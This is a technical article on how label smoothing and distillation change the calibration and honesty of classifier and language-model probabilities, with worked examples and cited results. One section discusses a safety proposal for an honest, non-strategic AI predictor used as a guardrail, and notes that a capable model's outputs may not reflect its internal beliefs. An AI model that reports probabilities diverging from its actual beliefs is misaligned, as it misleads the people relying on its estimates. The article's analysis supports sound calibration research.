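# What label smoothing and distillation do to the honesty of a model's probabilities

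## Honest probabilities, log loss and soft targets

A classifier sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes, and a language model predicts the next piece of a text. Both assign probabilities to the possible outcomes. During training, a loss function compares these probabilities with a label, and an optimiser adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. The usual label is a hard target, which puts probability 1 on the outcome that occurred and 0 on everything else. Label smoothing and distillation replace it with a soft target, which spreads probability over several outcomes. In label smoothing an engineer chooses this distribution, and in distillation another model supplies it. Soft targets often improve accuracy or save money, but they also change which probabilities minimise the loss. As a result, outcomes that the trained model gives a 70 percent probability may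 not happen 70 percent of the time.

### Scoring a single prediction

Suppose a model faces a question with four possible answers and gives them 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer that turned out to be right. With natural logarithms the model pays 0.36 if the first answer is right, 1.61 if the second is, and 2.30 if the third is. If the fourth is right the loss is infinite. (Real networks escape that last case. They compute a raw score for each outcome, called a logit, then exponentiate the logits and rescale them to sum to 1, a step called softmax that never returns an exact zero. The "0 percent" is a very small number, rounded.)

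Now suppose that 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent are also the true chances. Over many such questions, the model's log loss averages 0.80. More confident predictions of 90, 5, 5 and 0 percent would average 0.97, and less confident ones of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent would average 1.04. A loss is proper if its expected value is lowest when the model reports the true probabilities, and strictly proper if it is lowest only then. Log loss is strictly proper. As Haghtalab, Musco and Waggoner (2019) point out in *Toward a Characterization of Loss Functions for Distribution Learning*, the extra expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise.

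Reasonable-looking scores can fail this test. Take the rule that pays a model whatever probability it put on the right answer. The truthful report earns 0.54 on average, and a report of 100 percent on the first answer earns 0.70, so the rule pays for exaggeration. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, an influential treatment that reached its journal form in 2007, use this same rule to show that an intuitively appealing score can be improper. (They treat scores as rewards, so their signs run the other way from those here.)

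Log loss is also local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, is strictly proper but not local. When the first answer is right, the forecasts 70, 20, 10, 0 and 70, 10, 10, 10 both have a log loss of 0.36. The second forecast has the better Brier score, 0.12 against 0.14, because its error is spread evenly over the wrong answers.

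Log loss is essentially the only loss that is both proper and local. The result goes back to Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*. Dawid, Lauritzen and Parry (2011), in *Proper local scoring rules on discrete sample spaces*, state it for a finite set of outcomes. With more than two outcomes, a loss that depends only on the outcome x and its forecast probability p is proper exactly when it has the form a(x) − λ ln p, with λ positive. This is log loss, up to a scale and an offset that doesn't depend on the forecast. With two outcomes, the theorem doesn't single out log loss, because one probability determines the other and every loss is therefore local.

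Statisticians disagree about whether locality is worth having. Gneiting and Raftery call Bernardo's case for it open to debate, and mention atmospheric scientists who want forecasts to get credit for near misses. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) favors local scores, but concedes that locality alone doesn't determine which score to prefer. Haghtalab and colleagues add a practical reason for locality: a model can compute the probability of a given sentence, but nobody can write out a distribution over all English sentences up to a certain length.

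Locality matters more directly for soft targets. Cross-entropy against a soft target q′ is −Σ q′(k) ln p(k), summed over every outcome k that the label gives any weight. The formula is still that of log loss, but the loss now depends on probabilities the model gave to outcomes that did not happen.

### Calibration and discrimination

A strictly proper loss rewards the truth on average, and a real model may still miss it. Calibration is the usual check: of the claims to which a model gives 80 percent, about 80 percent should be true. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write this as P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p for every p, where confidence means the probability of the model's top answer. Nobody can verify that exactly from a finite sample, so researchers sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration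 error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Discrimination is a different quality that measures how well a model's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low that confidence is overall. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| | Confidence on its 60 right answers | Confidence on its 40 wrong answers | ECE | Discrimination |
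|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0 | none |
| Model B | 99% | 90% | 0.37 | perfect |

A user of Model A can plan for 40 errors but can't tell which answers are wrong. A user of Model B can catch every error by discarding answers below 95 percent, as long as nobody treats the numbers as accurate probabilities. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, makes the general point that calibration reveals how many events will occur but not which ones. Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Relabelling its 99 as 100 and its 90 as 0 would fix its calibration completely, whereas no relabelling can rank Model A's answers, because they all have the same probability.

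ECE has limits too, because its value depends on how the researcher draws the bins, and the standard form above measures only the calibration of the top answer. For the prediction of 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent, ECE would use the 70 but not how the model divided the other 30. Soft targets change that division, so a good ECE after smoothing or distillation doesn't show whether the probabilities of the other answers are honest.

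### Overconfident networks and temperature scaling

Log loss is strictly proper, so networks trained on it should be roughly calibrated, and older ones were. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate but far worse calibrated, with an ECE of 16.5 percent compared with 4.9 percent for LeNet. Its average confidence was well above its accuracy. On most of their image and text datasets, ECE was between 4 and 10 percent.

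Their explanation is based on the difference between expected loss and training loss. Properness holds for the expectation over the true distribution, but a training set is finite and a large network can fit nearly all of it. Once the network classifies the training examples correctly, it can lower the loss further only by becoming more confident about them. In one run, test error fell from 29 to 27 percent while log loss on the test data got worse. Greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker penalties on large weights were all associated with worse calibration, though Guo and colleagues don't claim that they caused it. Training on hard targets can therefore produce overconfident probabilities, and a soft target that lowers the network's confidence may bring them closer to the truth.

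Temperature scaling, the remedy they recommend, doesn't change training. It divides all the logits by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution and one below 1 sharpens it. At T = 2 the prediction 70, 20, 10, 0 becomes roughly 52, 28, 20, 0, and at T = 0.5 it becomes 91, 7, 2, 0. The order of the answers never changes, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers pick the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out data, which takes a fraction of a second. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 16.5 to 1.3 percent on the 110-layer ResNet, and on the image datasets as a whole it beat methods with many more parameters.

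Temperature scaling has since become a standard point of comparison. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) applies it partly because differences in models' overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration, and work on its elementary mathematical properties continues in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026). The comparison is awkward for smoothing and distillation, because an engineer could perhaps get the same calibration benefit by adjusting one number after ordinary training.

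### Where soft targets come from

Label smoothing mixes each hard target with a small share, ε, of the uniform distribution. If there are K classes, the correct one gets 1 − ε + ε/K and every other class gets ε/K. With four answers and ε = 0.1, the label gives 92.5% to the correct answer and 2.5% to each of the others, for every question. The method comes from *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015), by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who used ε = 0.1 on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, and gained about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. They worried that a network that learns to put full probability on every training label might not generalise. They also worried that it would be slow to adapt, because the loss on hard targets keeps pushing the correct logit away from the rest without limit. Smoothing stops this because the loss starts to rise once the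 correct logit is too far above the others.

Szegedy and colleagues describe the smoothed label as the result of swapping the true label for a random one with probability ε. They concede that making the model less confident may be undesirable if the goal is to maximise the likelihood of the training labels. So they presented the method as a regulariser to reduce overfitting, and did not promise that the resulting probabilities would be right. It spread quickly, and *Learning with Retrospection* (2020) lists later image classifiers, speech recognition and machine translation among its uses. Researchers were still proposing variants in 2025, including *Label Smoothing++*.

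Distillation takes its soft target from another model, the teacher, which is usually a large network or an average of several. The teacher assigns probabilities to all the classes, and a smaller student learns to match them. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the example of a photograph labelled "cat" to which the teacher assigns 72 percent cat, 20 percent fox, 6 percent dog and 2 percent rabbit. Unlike a smoothed label, this target varies with the picture and carries information about it. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name and usual recipe in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, and they credit Rich Caruana and his collaborators with an earlier version. In their example, a good classifier will hardly ever mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking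 it for a carrot.

Such ratios between tiny probabilities barely affect the loss, so Hinton and colleagues raise the temperature of both teacher and student during training, then set the student's back to 1. They usually add a smaller loss term for the correct hard label. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one trained in the ordinary way made 146. Training the small network to also match the large one's outputs at temperature 20 reduced its errors to 74. In another test, they removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected one bias term, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher assigned to images of other digits.

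People distil mainly to get most of a large model's performance at a small model's running cost. The review by Fang and colleagues finds the practice throughout machine learning in 2026, from computer vision and scientific modelling to the deployment of large language models. In language models, the student may match the teacher's probabilities token by token (a token is a word or part of one), or it may train on text the teacher wrote. Training on the teacher's text brings back hard targets, but they come from the teacher's distribution instead of the world's. In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. In all these versions, the student inherits whatever is wrong with the teacher's probabilities.

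A soft target can also come from people. If ten annotators look at the same blurry photograph and seven choose cat, two fox and one dog, the vote shares give a label of 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A majority vote would discard the disagreement, which is often the most informative thing about an ambiguous picture or a borderline insult. The formula in Szegedy and colleagues' paper works with any distribution as a label, so it covers this case unchanged. Vote shares are closely related to hard targets, because the average log loss over the ten separate hard labels equals the cross-entropy against those shares. The label adds nothing to the ten observations it pools, but they are observations of how annotators answer, and seven people out of ten can be wrong. Collecting ten judgments per example also costs more than collecting one.

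### Three senses of honesty

Gneiting and Raftery write that proper scores encourage a forecaster to be honest. They have in mind a person who holds a private belief and makes a public report. If she computes her expected score from her own belief, her best report is that belief. A network's training loss, by contrast, compares its outputs with labels and has no term for what the network represents internally. "Honest" can therefore mean at least three things for a model, and a training method may preserve one while damaging another.

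Calibration tests whether a model's output probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. The output probabilities may also match the model's internal state, which researchers examine with a probe, a small classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the chance that the answer is right, from the network's hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to its output). A language model can also write "I am 60 percent sure" in its answer. This stated confidence is generated text with no guaranteed connection to the probabilities in the output distribution, and researchers can compare it with either actual outcomes or the internal state.

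Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time on some kind of question, and a probe of its hidden states gives a 95 percent chance of success. Its output distribution assigns the answer 80 percent, and the confidence stated in its text is 60 percent. The network contains accurate information about its chance of success, but the output distribution and the text both understate it. Another model might have all three numbers at 80 percent and be right only half the time, so its probabilities would be consistent with each other but too high. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the hidden states, not that the network uses it.

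### A safety argument that depends on the training objective

These distinctions matter in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that estimates how probable statements about the world are and has no stake in the consequences of its answers. They define "honest" as "calibrated, fair, and non-strategic", and add that an honest predictor can still be mistaken. Their standard is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities obtained by conditioning a fixed prior on a fixed dataset.

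Bengio and colleagues require training to minimise an objective that is zero when the predictor agrees with the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. They do not specify a loss function, but they rule out any explicit training signal that favours a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. For their safety argument, they group possible predictors into bands by their value on the objective. They assume that dangerous predictors are rare within each band, because sustained harm would take many coordinated errors, and that training without a signal from consequences does not directly favour them. They use these assumptions to derive an upper bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor.

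Read literally, that requirement rules out smoothing every label, because doing so moves the objective's minimiser towards the uniform distribution. The size of the effect could matter, because the design also uses the predictor as a guardrail that withholds an answer when the predicted log-odds of harm rise too far above those of staying silent. With a yes-or-no label and ε = 0.1, the smoothed target for a certain "no" gives "yes" a probability of 5 percent. If the true chance of harm were one in a thousand, a prediction of 5 percent would overstate the odds about fiftyfold. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a capable model's outputs need not reflect its internal beliefs. They describe their design as a partial answer to that problem and argue that their guarantee does not require a full one.

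## What each training target asks for in theory

For any training target, a short calculation gives the distribution that an ideal learner would output if it had unlimited data and enough capacity to represent any distribution for any input. With hard targets, this is the true distribution of labels for that input. Training on soft targets instead gives the average of those targets, even if it is far from the true distribution. Real networks fall well short of the ideal, but the calculation separates errors caused by the target from errors caused by the network or the data.

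### The distribution that minimises each loss

Take all inputs of one kind, for which the K possible outcomes have true chances p. Write t for the training target and m for the model's prediction. Cross-entropy against the target splits into two parts:

−Σ t(k) ln m(k) = −Σ t(k) ln t(k) + Σ t(k) ln(t(k)/m(k))

The first part doesn't depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence again, this time between the target and the prediction, so the best prediction is the target. If the target varies between examples, as hard labels do, only its average matters, because the loss is linear in the target t.

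For each kind of input, a model minimises the loss by predicting the average of its training targets. Hard labels put probability 1 on outcome k in a share p(k) of the examples, so they average to p. Smoothed labels average to (1 − ε)p + ε/K. If a teacher always outputs q for this kind of input, its targets average to q. If the loss puts weight β on the teacher and 1 − β on hard labels, the minimiser is (1 − β)p + βq. Label smoothing is the special case where β equals ε and the teacher gives every outcome probability 1/K whatever the input.

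| Training target | Best prediction when the true chances are 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent |
|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70, 20, 10, 0 |
| Smoothed labels, ε = 0.1 | 65.5, 20.5, 11.5, 2.5 |
| A teacher that outputs 90, 5, 5, 0 | 90, 5, 5, 0 |
| Half hard labels, half that teacher | 80, 12.5, 7.5, 0 |

Smoothing moves every probability a tenth of the way towards 25 percent, so an ideal learner becomes underconfident about its top answer and gives 2.5 percent to an outcome that never happens. Its average log loss on real outcomes rises from 0.80 to 0.83.

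Anyone who knows ε can undo this exactly: subtract ε/K from each output and divide by 1 − ε. For the top answer, (0.655 − 0.025)/0.9 = 0.7. The map also preserves the order of the outcomes. Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020), in *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, point out that the most probable class stays on top for any ε below 1, so smoothing need not cost accuracy. An ideal learner therefore loses no information. Its outputs are in different units, so to speak. (Real smoothed networks do lose some of the ranking, for reasons that belong with the experiments on image classifiers.)

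Temperature scaling changes a model's overall confidence, as smoothing does, but it does not undo smoothing. A temperature of about 0.88 raises the top answer from 65.5% back to 70%, but the full prediction is then 70%, 18.6%, 9.6% and 1.7%. The fourth answer, which is impossible, keeps most of the probability that smoothing gave it. An engineer who repairs a smoothed model by temperature and checks only the top answer would miss this error.

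### Rare events

Label smoothing distorts a 70 percent chance mildly but rare events severely, at least in relative terms. With two outcomes and ε = 0.1, a true chance of 0.1 percent becomes 0.9 × 0.1 + 5 = 5.09 percent, and a true chance of one in a million becomes 5.00009 percent. The first event is a thousand times as likely as the second, but their smoothed probabilities differ by only 0.09 percentage points.

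In principle the inverse map recovers both numbers, but only if the network's outputs are very precise. If a network outputs 5.19 percent where it should output 5.09, the recovered risk is 0.21 percent, about twice the true value. If it outputs 4.9 percent, the recovered probability is negative, about −0.11 percent.

Label smoothing spreads a total probability of ε evenly across all classes, so adding classes lowers the minimum each one gets but not the total. With 1,000 classes and ε = 0.1, each class gets at least 0.01 percent. A class with a true probability of one in a million therefore gets about 100 times too much, and the wrong classes together get about 10 percent even when the answer is certain.

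### When undoing the smoothing fails

The inverse map recovers the average label the network has learned, which may be far from the true probabilities when data is finite. With four classes and ε = 0.1, a network that memorises its training set gives the correct class of each training example a probability of 92.5 percent, with its logit ln 37 ≈ 3.6 above the others. Inverting 92.5 percent gives 100 percent, which restores the overconfidence that smoothing was supposed to prevent.

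Limited capacity is a separate problem. Yamasaki and Tanaka (2023), in *Label Smoothing is Robustification against Model Misspecification*, consider logistic regression, where the log-odds are a linear function of the inputs. Suppose the true log-odds have that form and run from very negative to very positive. With two outcomes and ε = 0.1, smoothing keeps the probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, so their log-odds stay within about ±2.9. A sloping line can't stay within those limits over an unlimited range, so the model can't represent the smoothed probabilities, even though it could represent the true ones exactly. Training gives only an approximate fit, and inverting the smoothing on that fit doesn't recover the right coefficients, even with unlimited data.

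A softmax output can fall below ε/K. Yamasaki and Tanaka show that the inverse map can then return vectors such as (−0.1, 1.1, 0, …, 0), which they consider inappropriate as probability estimates.

They propose changing the loss instead, by smoothing the model's output as well as the label before comparing them. The two distortions cancel, so the true probabilities again minimise the expected loss without any later correction. In a test with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the error rate from 7.8 to 7.0 percent at ε = 0.2 and from 9.5 to 7.4 percent at ε = 0.8. They chose the best training epoch by performance on the test data, which biases both methods' error rates downward, and error rates don't measure calibration. When the model is correctly specified, the modified loss also uses data less efficiently than plain log loss. In their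 least favourable simulated case at ε = 0.2, it would need about 30 percent more examples for the same precision.

Researchers on label noise use the same inverse map to recover clean probabilities from corrupted labels. *Robustness and Reliability When Training With Noisy Labels* (2021) explains that a strictly proper loss on such labels recovers the distribution of the noisy labels. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) proposes backward correction, which multiplies the losses by the inverse of the noise matrix (a table of the chances that each label turns into each other one). In expectation, this restores the minimiser for clean labels. *To Smooth or Not?* (2021) shows that, for symmetric noise, backward correction is equivalent to label smoothing with a negative rate. If 5 percent of yes-or-no labels have flipped, the right rate is about −0.11, which reverses smoothing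 with ε = 0.1.

The guarantee did not hold when tested on a deep network. Lukasik and colleagues replaced 20 percent of the training labels in CIFAR-100 with random ones and trained a 32-layer ResNet. Backward correction at the matching strength raised the expected calibration error from 0.111 to 0.266. The corrected networks became more confident in both the correct labels and the corrupted ones. The correction is right on average over possible draws of the noise, but the network had fitted one particular draw.

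### Is locality the problem?

Soft targets make the loss non-local, but that is not what makes the model's probabilities dishonest. Although log loss is essentially the only loss that is both local and proper, a few counterexamples show that non-local losses can also be proper.

If the soft target equals the true p, the loss is non-local and p minimises it. The Brier score is also non-local, and it is strictly proper. Yamasaki and Tanaka's modified loss uses smoothed labels, but the true probabilities still minimise it. As ε approaches 1, the rescaled loss approaches the squared error between label and prediction, which is the Brier score.

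A loss can be local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred, and still reward inaccurate probabilities. This happens when the model's output is smoothed but the labels are left hard. The loss is then −ln((1 − ε)m(y) + ε/K), where m(y) is the model's probability for the outcome y that occurred and K is the number of possible outcomes. If the true chances are 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent and ε = 0.1, the prediction that minimizes the expected loss is about 73, 19, 8 and 0 percent, which overstates the chance of the most likely outcome.

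Yet that same loss is honest if a tenth of the labels really have been replaced with random ones, because the output smoothing then matches the label corruption. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) formalises this using T-proper losses, where T is the matrix that turns true outcomes into observed labels. A loss is T-proper if the true probabilities minimise its expected value when the labels have passed through T. Whether a loss is honest therefore depends on how the labels were produced as well as on the loss itself. Label smoothing deliberately corrupts the labels, then scores the model as if they were clean.

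So the distortion comes from the target. Locality does help indirectly, because a local loss leaves no place to insert an opinion about the outcomes that did not happen, though someone can still supply a false label.

### Uniform, teacher, annotator and true targets

The uniform part of a smoothed label is false for almost every input, but the error is the same everywhere and the engineer knows its size. *probly* (2026) describes a variant called label relaxation, which does not require an even split. It accepts any prediction that gives the wrong classes at most α in total, without penalty, and penalises other predictions by their KL divergence from the nearest acceptable one. If α = 0.1 and the outcome is certain, the model can give the correct class any probability from 90 to 100 percent without penalty. The loss no longer forces the model to report a wrong probability, but it also doesn't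 favour the true value of 100 percent over the rest of that range.

A teacher's output is an estimate of p. It may be close, but the engineer training the student rarely knows where it is wrong or by how much, and so usually can't remove the error with a formula afterwards.

Annotator frequencies are a noisy estimate of how people label the input. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) argues that cross-entropy against these frequencies is strictly proper for that distribution, whereas majority votes lead a model to the wrong one. If 70 percent of people would call a picture a cat, the majority of a large panel says "cat" every time, and a model trained on majority votes does best by reporting 100 percent. According to the paper, a calibration method with many parameters did worse than temperature scaling when both used voted labels because a more flexible method reaches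 the wrong answer more reliably. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes measuring the harm by choosing one temperature with hard labels and another with the annotators' distributions, then comparing the Brier scores that the two temperatures get against those distributions.

The true p would be the best target, better even than the hard labels it generates. If a model already predicts the correct probabilities of 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent, its loss on single hard labels averages 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.70. With p as the target, the loss is 0.80 every time. The same prediction minimises the expected loss for both targets, but hard labels give a far noisier estimate of that loss. In *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021) prove that, for any fixed predictor, the average loss against the true probabilities has no more variance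 than the average loss against hard labels. In their simulation with known probabilities, a linear student trained on p was noticeably more accurate than one trained on hard labels, mostly when it had few examples.

### Why an imperfect teacher can still help

Nobody has the true p to train on. Menon and colleagues extend the argument to a teacher with probabilities q that are only approximately right. Roughly, they bound the expected squared gap between the loss the student trains on and the loss it should be minimising:

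E[gap²] ≤ (1/N) × variance of the teacher-weighted loss + constant × (average distance between q and p)²

N is the number of training examples. The first term, which comes from sampling noise, shrinks as N grows, but the second, the teacher's own error, does not. A teacher helps when it removes more noise than the error it adds.

Suppose an event has a true chance of 30 percent, and a student can learn about it from n hard labels or from a teacher that assigns it 35 percent. The observed frequency in the labels has an expected squared error of 0.21/n, while the teacher has a fixed squared error of 0.0025. The teacher is more accurate until n reaches 84, where the two errors are equal. An equal mix of the two then has half the expected squared error of either, which is a good reason to combine hard labels with a teacher.

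Label smoothing also accepts some bias to reduce noise, but its teacher is cruder because it gives every outcome the same probability. For the 30 percent event, ε = 0.1 reduces the expected squared error as long as n is below about 100. For an event with a true chance of 0.1 percent, smoothing increases the squared error at every n, because a bias of 5 percentage points outweighs any reduction in noise. Smoothing does better here under log loss, because a few dozen labels will probably contain no such event, and a predicted frequency of zero gives an infinite loss the first time one happens.

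The bound also explains why a more accurate teacher can produce a worse student. On CIFAR-100, Menon and colleagues trained ResNet teachers with depths from 8 to 56 layers and distilled each into an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their log loss and calibration got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the most accurate student. On a synthetic problem, they built teachers that were equally accurate but had probabilities distorted to varying degrees, and the undistorted teacher produced the best student.

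These experiments measure the student's accuracy, so they support the argument about its probabilities only indirectly. Menon and colleagues also caution that their bound may be loose and is not a lower bound. It assumes that the loss is bounded, which is true of log loss only if the logits are bounded, and that the teacher and student train on separate data. In practice they often share data, and a teacher that has memorised the student's training set passes on little more than the hard labels.

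### Where the temperature goes

The effect of a distillation temperature T on honesty depends on whether the engineer applies it to both models, as Hinton and colleagues did, or only to the teacher. If the engineer divides both models' logits by T, a student that matches the teacher's softened outputs also matches its logits, up to a constant that softmax ignores, so it gives the teacher's ordinary probabilities when its temperature is set back to 1. If the engineer divides only the teacher's logits by T, the student's ordinary probabilities match the teacher's flattened ones.

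Suppose the true probabilities of four classes are 70, 20, 10 and 0 percent. A teacher with honest probabilities outputs those numbers, while an overconfident teacher whose logits are twice as large as they should be outputs about 91, 7, 2 and 0 percent.

| | T = 2 on both models | T = 2 on the teacher only |
|---|---|---|
| Student of the honest teacher | 70, 20, 10, 0 | 52, 28, 20, 0 |
| Student of the overconfident teacher | 91, 7, 2, 0 | 70, 20, 10, 0 |

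If distillation applies the same temperature to both models, the student learns to copy the teacher's confidence, whether or not that confidence is well calibrated. If it applies the temperature T only to the teacher, the student learns to match the teacher's temperature-scaled probabilities. This improves the student's calibration if T is close to the value that would calibrate the teacher, and worsens it if the teacher was already calibrated.

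Networks trained on hard labels tend to be overconfident, so the teacher-only version often works better. Zhang and Sabuncu (2020), in *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, use it throughout and find that it can give significantly better calibration. They suspect that also applying a temperature to the student pushes its logits up during training and makes it overconfident, which fits the lower left cell of the table. Menon and colleagues also treat the teacher's temperature as a way to improve the teacher's probabilities. When they distilled a 32-layer ResNet into a 14-layer one, the teacher's squared error was lowest at T = 2 and the student's accuracy was highest at T = 3.

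Distillation can also include a loss term for the hard labels. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) gives a version in which the student matches the hard labels at temperature 1 and the teacher at temperature T, with weights 1 − β and β. If the teacher is honest, the true probabilities p minimise both terms. Otherwise the best solution is a compromise between p and the teacher's probabilities q, and it equals the simple mixture (1 − β)p + βq only when T is 1.

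### When the student cannot match the teacher

All of this assumes that the student can reproduce its target. A small student often can't, and then the choice of divergence matters. Minimizing cross-entropy against the teacher is equivalent to minimizing the forward KL divergence, Σ q ln(q/m), which weights each outcome by the teacher's probability, q. Reverse KL, Σ m ln(m/q), weights each outcome by the student's probability, m. Both are zero only when m equals q, so a student that could match the teacher exactly would learn the same probabilities with either.

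A student that can't tell two kinds of question apart must give both the same probability of "yes". If the two kinds are equally common and the teacher correctly assigns "yes" 99 percent on one and 50 percent on the other, forward KL leads the student to the ordinary average, 74.5 percent. "Yes" is correct for 74.5 percent of these questions, so the student is calibrated, though its probabilities are less informative than the teacher's.

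Reverse KL leads the student to average the teacher's log-probabilities instead and rescale the result, which gives 91 percent. This makes the student overconfident by more than 16 points, even though the teacher's probabilities were perfectly honest. Reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability where the teacher puts almost none, so a near-certain "yes" affects the result more than a coin flip does. With more than two outcomes, the student tends to give almost no probability to some that were possible according to the teacher. The same problem arises when the teacher has information that the student lacks, a case covered again in the tests of stated confidence.

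Reverse KL suits on-policy distillation because its average runs over text the student generated, but an engineer can also let the student write the text and compare the next-token distributions by forward KL. Fang and colleagues note that matching a language model's teacher token by token controls the student only in the contexts that occur in training, while in use the student has to continue its own earlier output. If the student trains on text that the teacher wrote, it recovers q only when that text is a fair sample. If the teacher always writes its most probable token, a token with a probability of 70 percent becomes a 100 percent target, as it does under majority voting. The truncated teacher distributions in the experiments on language models are a milder form of this.

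### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

Properness describes the best possible predictor, which no real network is. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a condition for calibration that also applies to imperfect predictors, for yes-or-no labels. The condition concerns post-processing, which means replacing every output v with some other number κ(v). For any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no post-processing lowers its expected loss. This follows from strict properness. If events with a predicted chance of 80 percent happen 70 percent of the time, replacing 80 with 70 lowers the loss. If they happen 80 percent of the time, no replacement lowers it.

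They also prove an approximate version restricted to gentle replacements, the kind that a few extra network layers could compute. For squared error, if the best gentle replacement would reduce the loss by an amount G, then

(calibration error)² ≤ G ≤ 2 × calibration error

where the calibration error is a smooth relative of ECE that needs no bins. A similar pair of bounds holds for log loss, with the replacements acting on logits. A network can therefore be nearly calibrated while being far from the truth, as long as training has used up the easy gains.

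In expectation, training on a smoothed yes-or-no label has the same effect as training on a hard label that is flipped with probability ε/2. So if no post-processing of a network's outputs can lower its smoothed loss, the network is perfectly calibrated to the flipped labels. Among the cases where it outputs v, the event really happens with frequency (v − ε/2)/(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, events it puts at 80 percent happen 83.3 percent of the time, and events it puts at 95 percent always happen. Replacing each v with the true frequency would restore calibration and lower the network's log loss on the real outcomes. This extends the earlier result about ideal learners to any model that post-processing can't improve on the smoothed loss, even one that discriminates poorly.

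That condition concerns the loss on new data. Like Guo and colleagues, Błasiok and colleagues trace the overconfidence of earlier image classifiers to the gap between this loss and the training loss, and they add that massive datasets nearly close the gap for newer models. Memorisation raises confidence and the smoothed target lowers it, so some value of ε may roughly cancel the overconfidence of a network trained on little data. The same ε would leave a network with plentiful data underconfident, because that network has no overconfidence to cancel. Błasiok and colleagues say the link to real networks is heuristic, and they leave the extension beyond yes-or-no labels to later work.

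### Soft targets as priors

A soft target can be read more charitably as a prior belief rather than a falsehood. Zhang and Sabuncu treat the unknown class probabilities of each input as a random quantity with a Dirichlet prior, a standard distribution over probability vectors. They then train the network to output the most probable vector given the prior and the label, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. If the prior favours no class and is the same for every input, the loss is the same as in label smoothing. If an earlier copy of the same network supplies a separate prior for each input, the result is close to self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture. Fang and colleagues derive the usual distillation loss in much the same way. In their terms, a miscalibrated teacher is a misspecified prior, and a user should trust the teacher less on inputs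 where it is unreliable.

The prior in label smoothing amounts to adding a fraction of an imaginary observation, spread evenly over the classes, for each real label. With ε = 0.1, that fraction is 0.11. Some smoothing is sensible for a blurry photograph with a single label, since one label hardly proves that every other class is impossible.

But this prior keeps the same influence however much data accumulate, whereas a prior's influence normally shrinks. Suppose a model sees 1,000 labels for the same kind of input, and one of four classes never occurs. A fixed prior worth 0.11 observations would give that class a probability of about 0.003 percent. Label smoothing gives it 2.5 percent, whether after a thousand labels or a million, because each label adds another 0.11 imaginary observations. The prior in Fang and colleagues' derivation likewise has one factor per training example, so it grows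 as fast as the evidence does. Calling label smoothing a prior therefore would not make it compatible with the safety proposal of Bengio and colleagues, whose honest predictor conditions a fixed prior on the data.

In self-distillation, the prior comes from a network already trained on the same labels. Fang and colleagues call this a cyclic dependence and warn that it can repeat early mistakes and reinforce overconfidence when the first network was poorly calibrated.

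## Experiments on label smoothing in image classifiers

Label smoothing may roughly cancel the overconfidence that an image classifier develops by memorising its training set. Müller and colleagues measured how well this works on two image datasets by comparing it with temperature scaling of a network trained on hard labels.

| ECE | Hard labels | Hard labels, then temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
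|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 56-layer ResNet | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |

Both networks were overconfident without label smoothing or temperature scaling. Label smoothing removed most of the calibration error on CIFAR-100 and half of it on ImageNet, where Müller and colleagues did not tune ε extensively. Temperature scaling reduced the error slightly more on both datasets.

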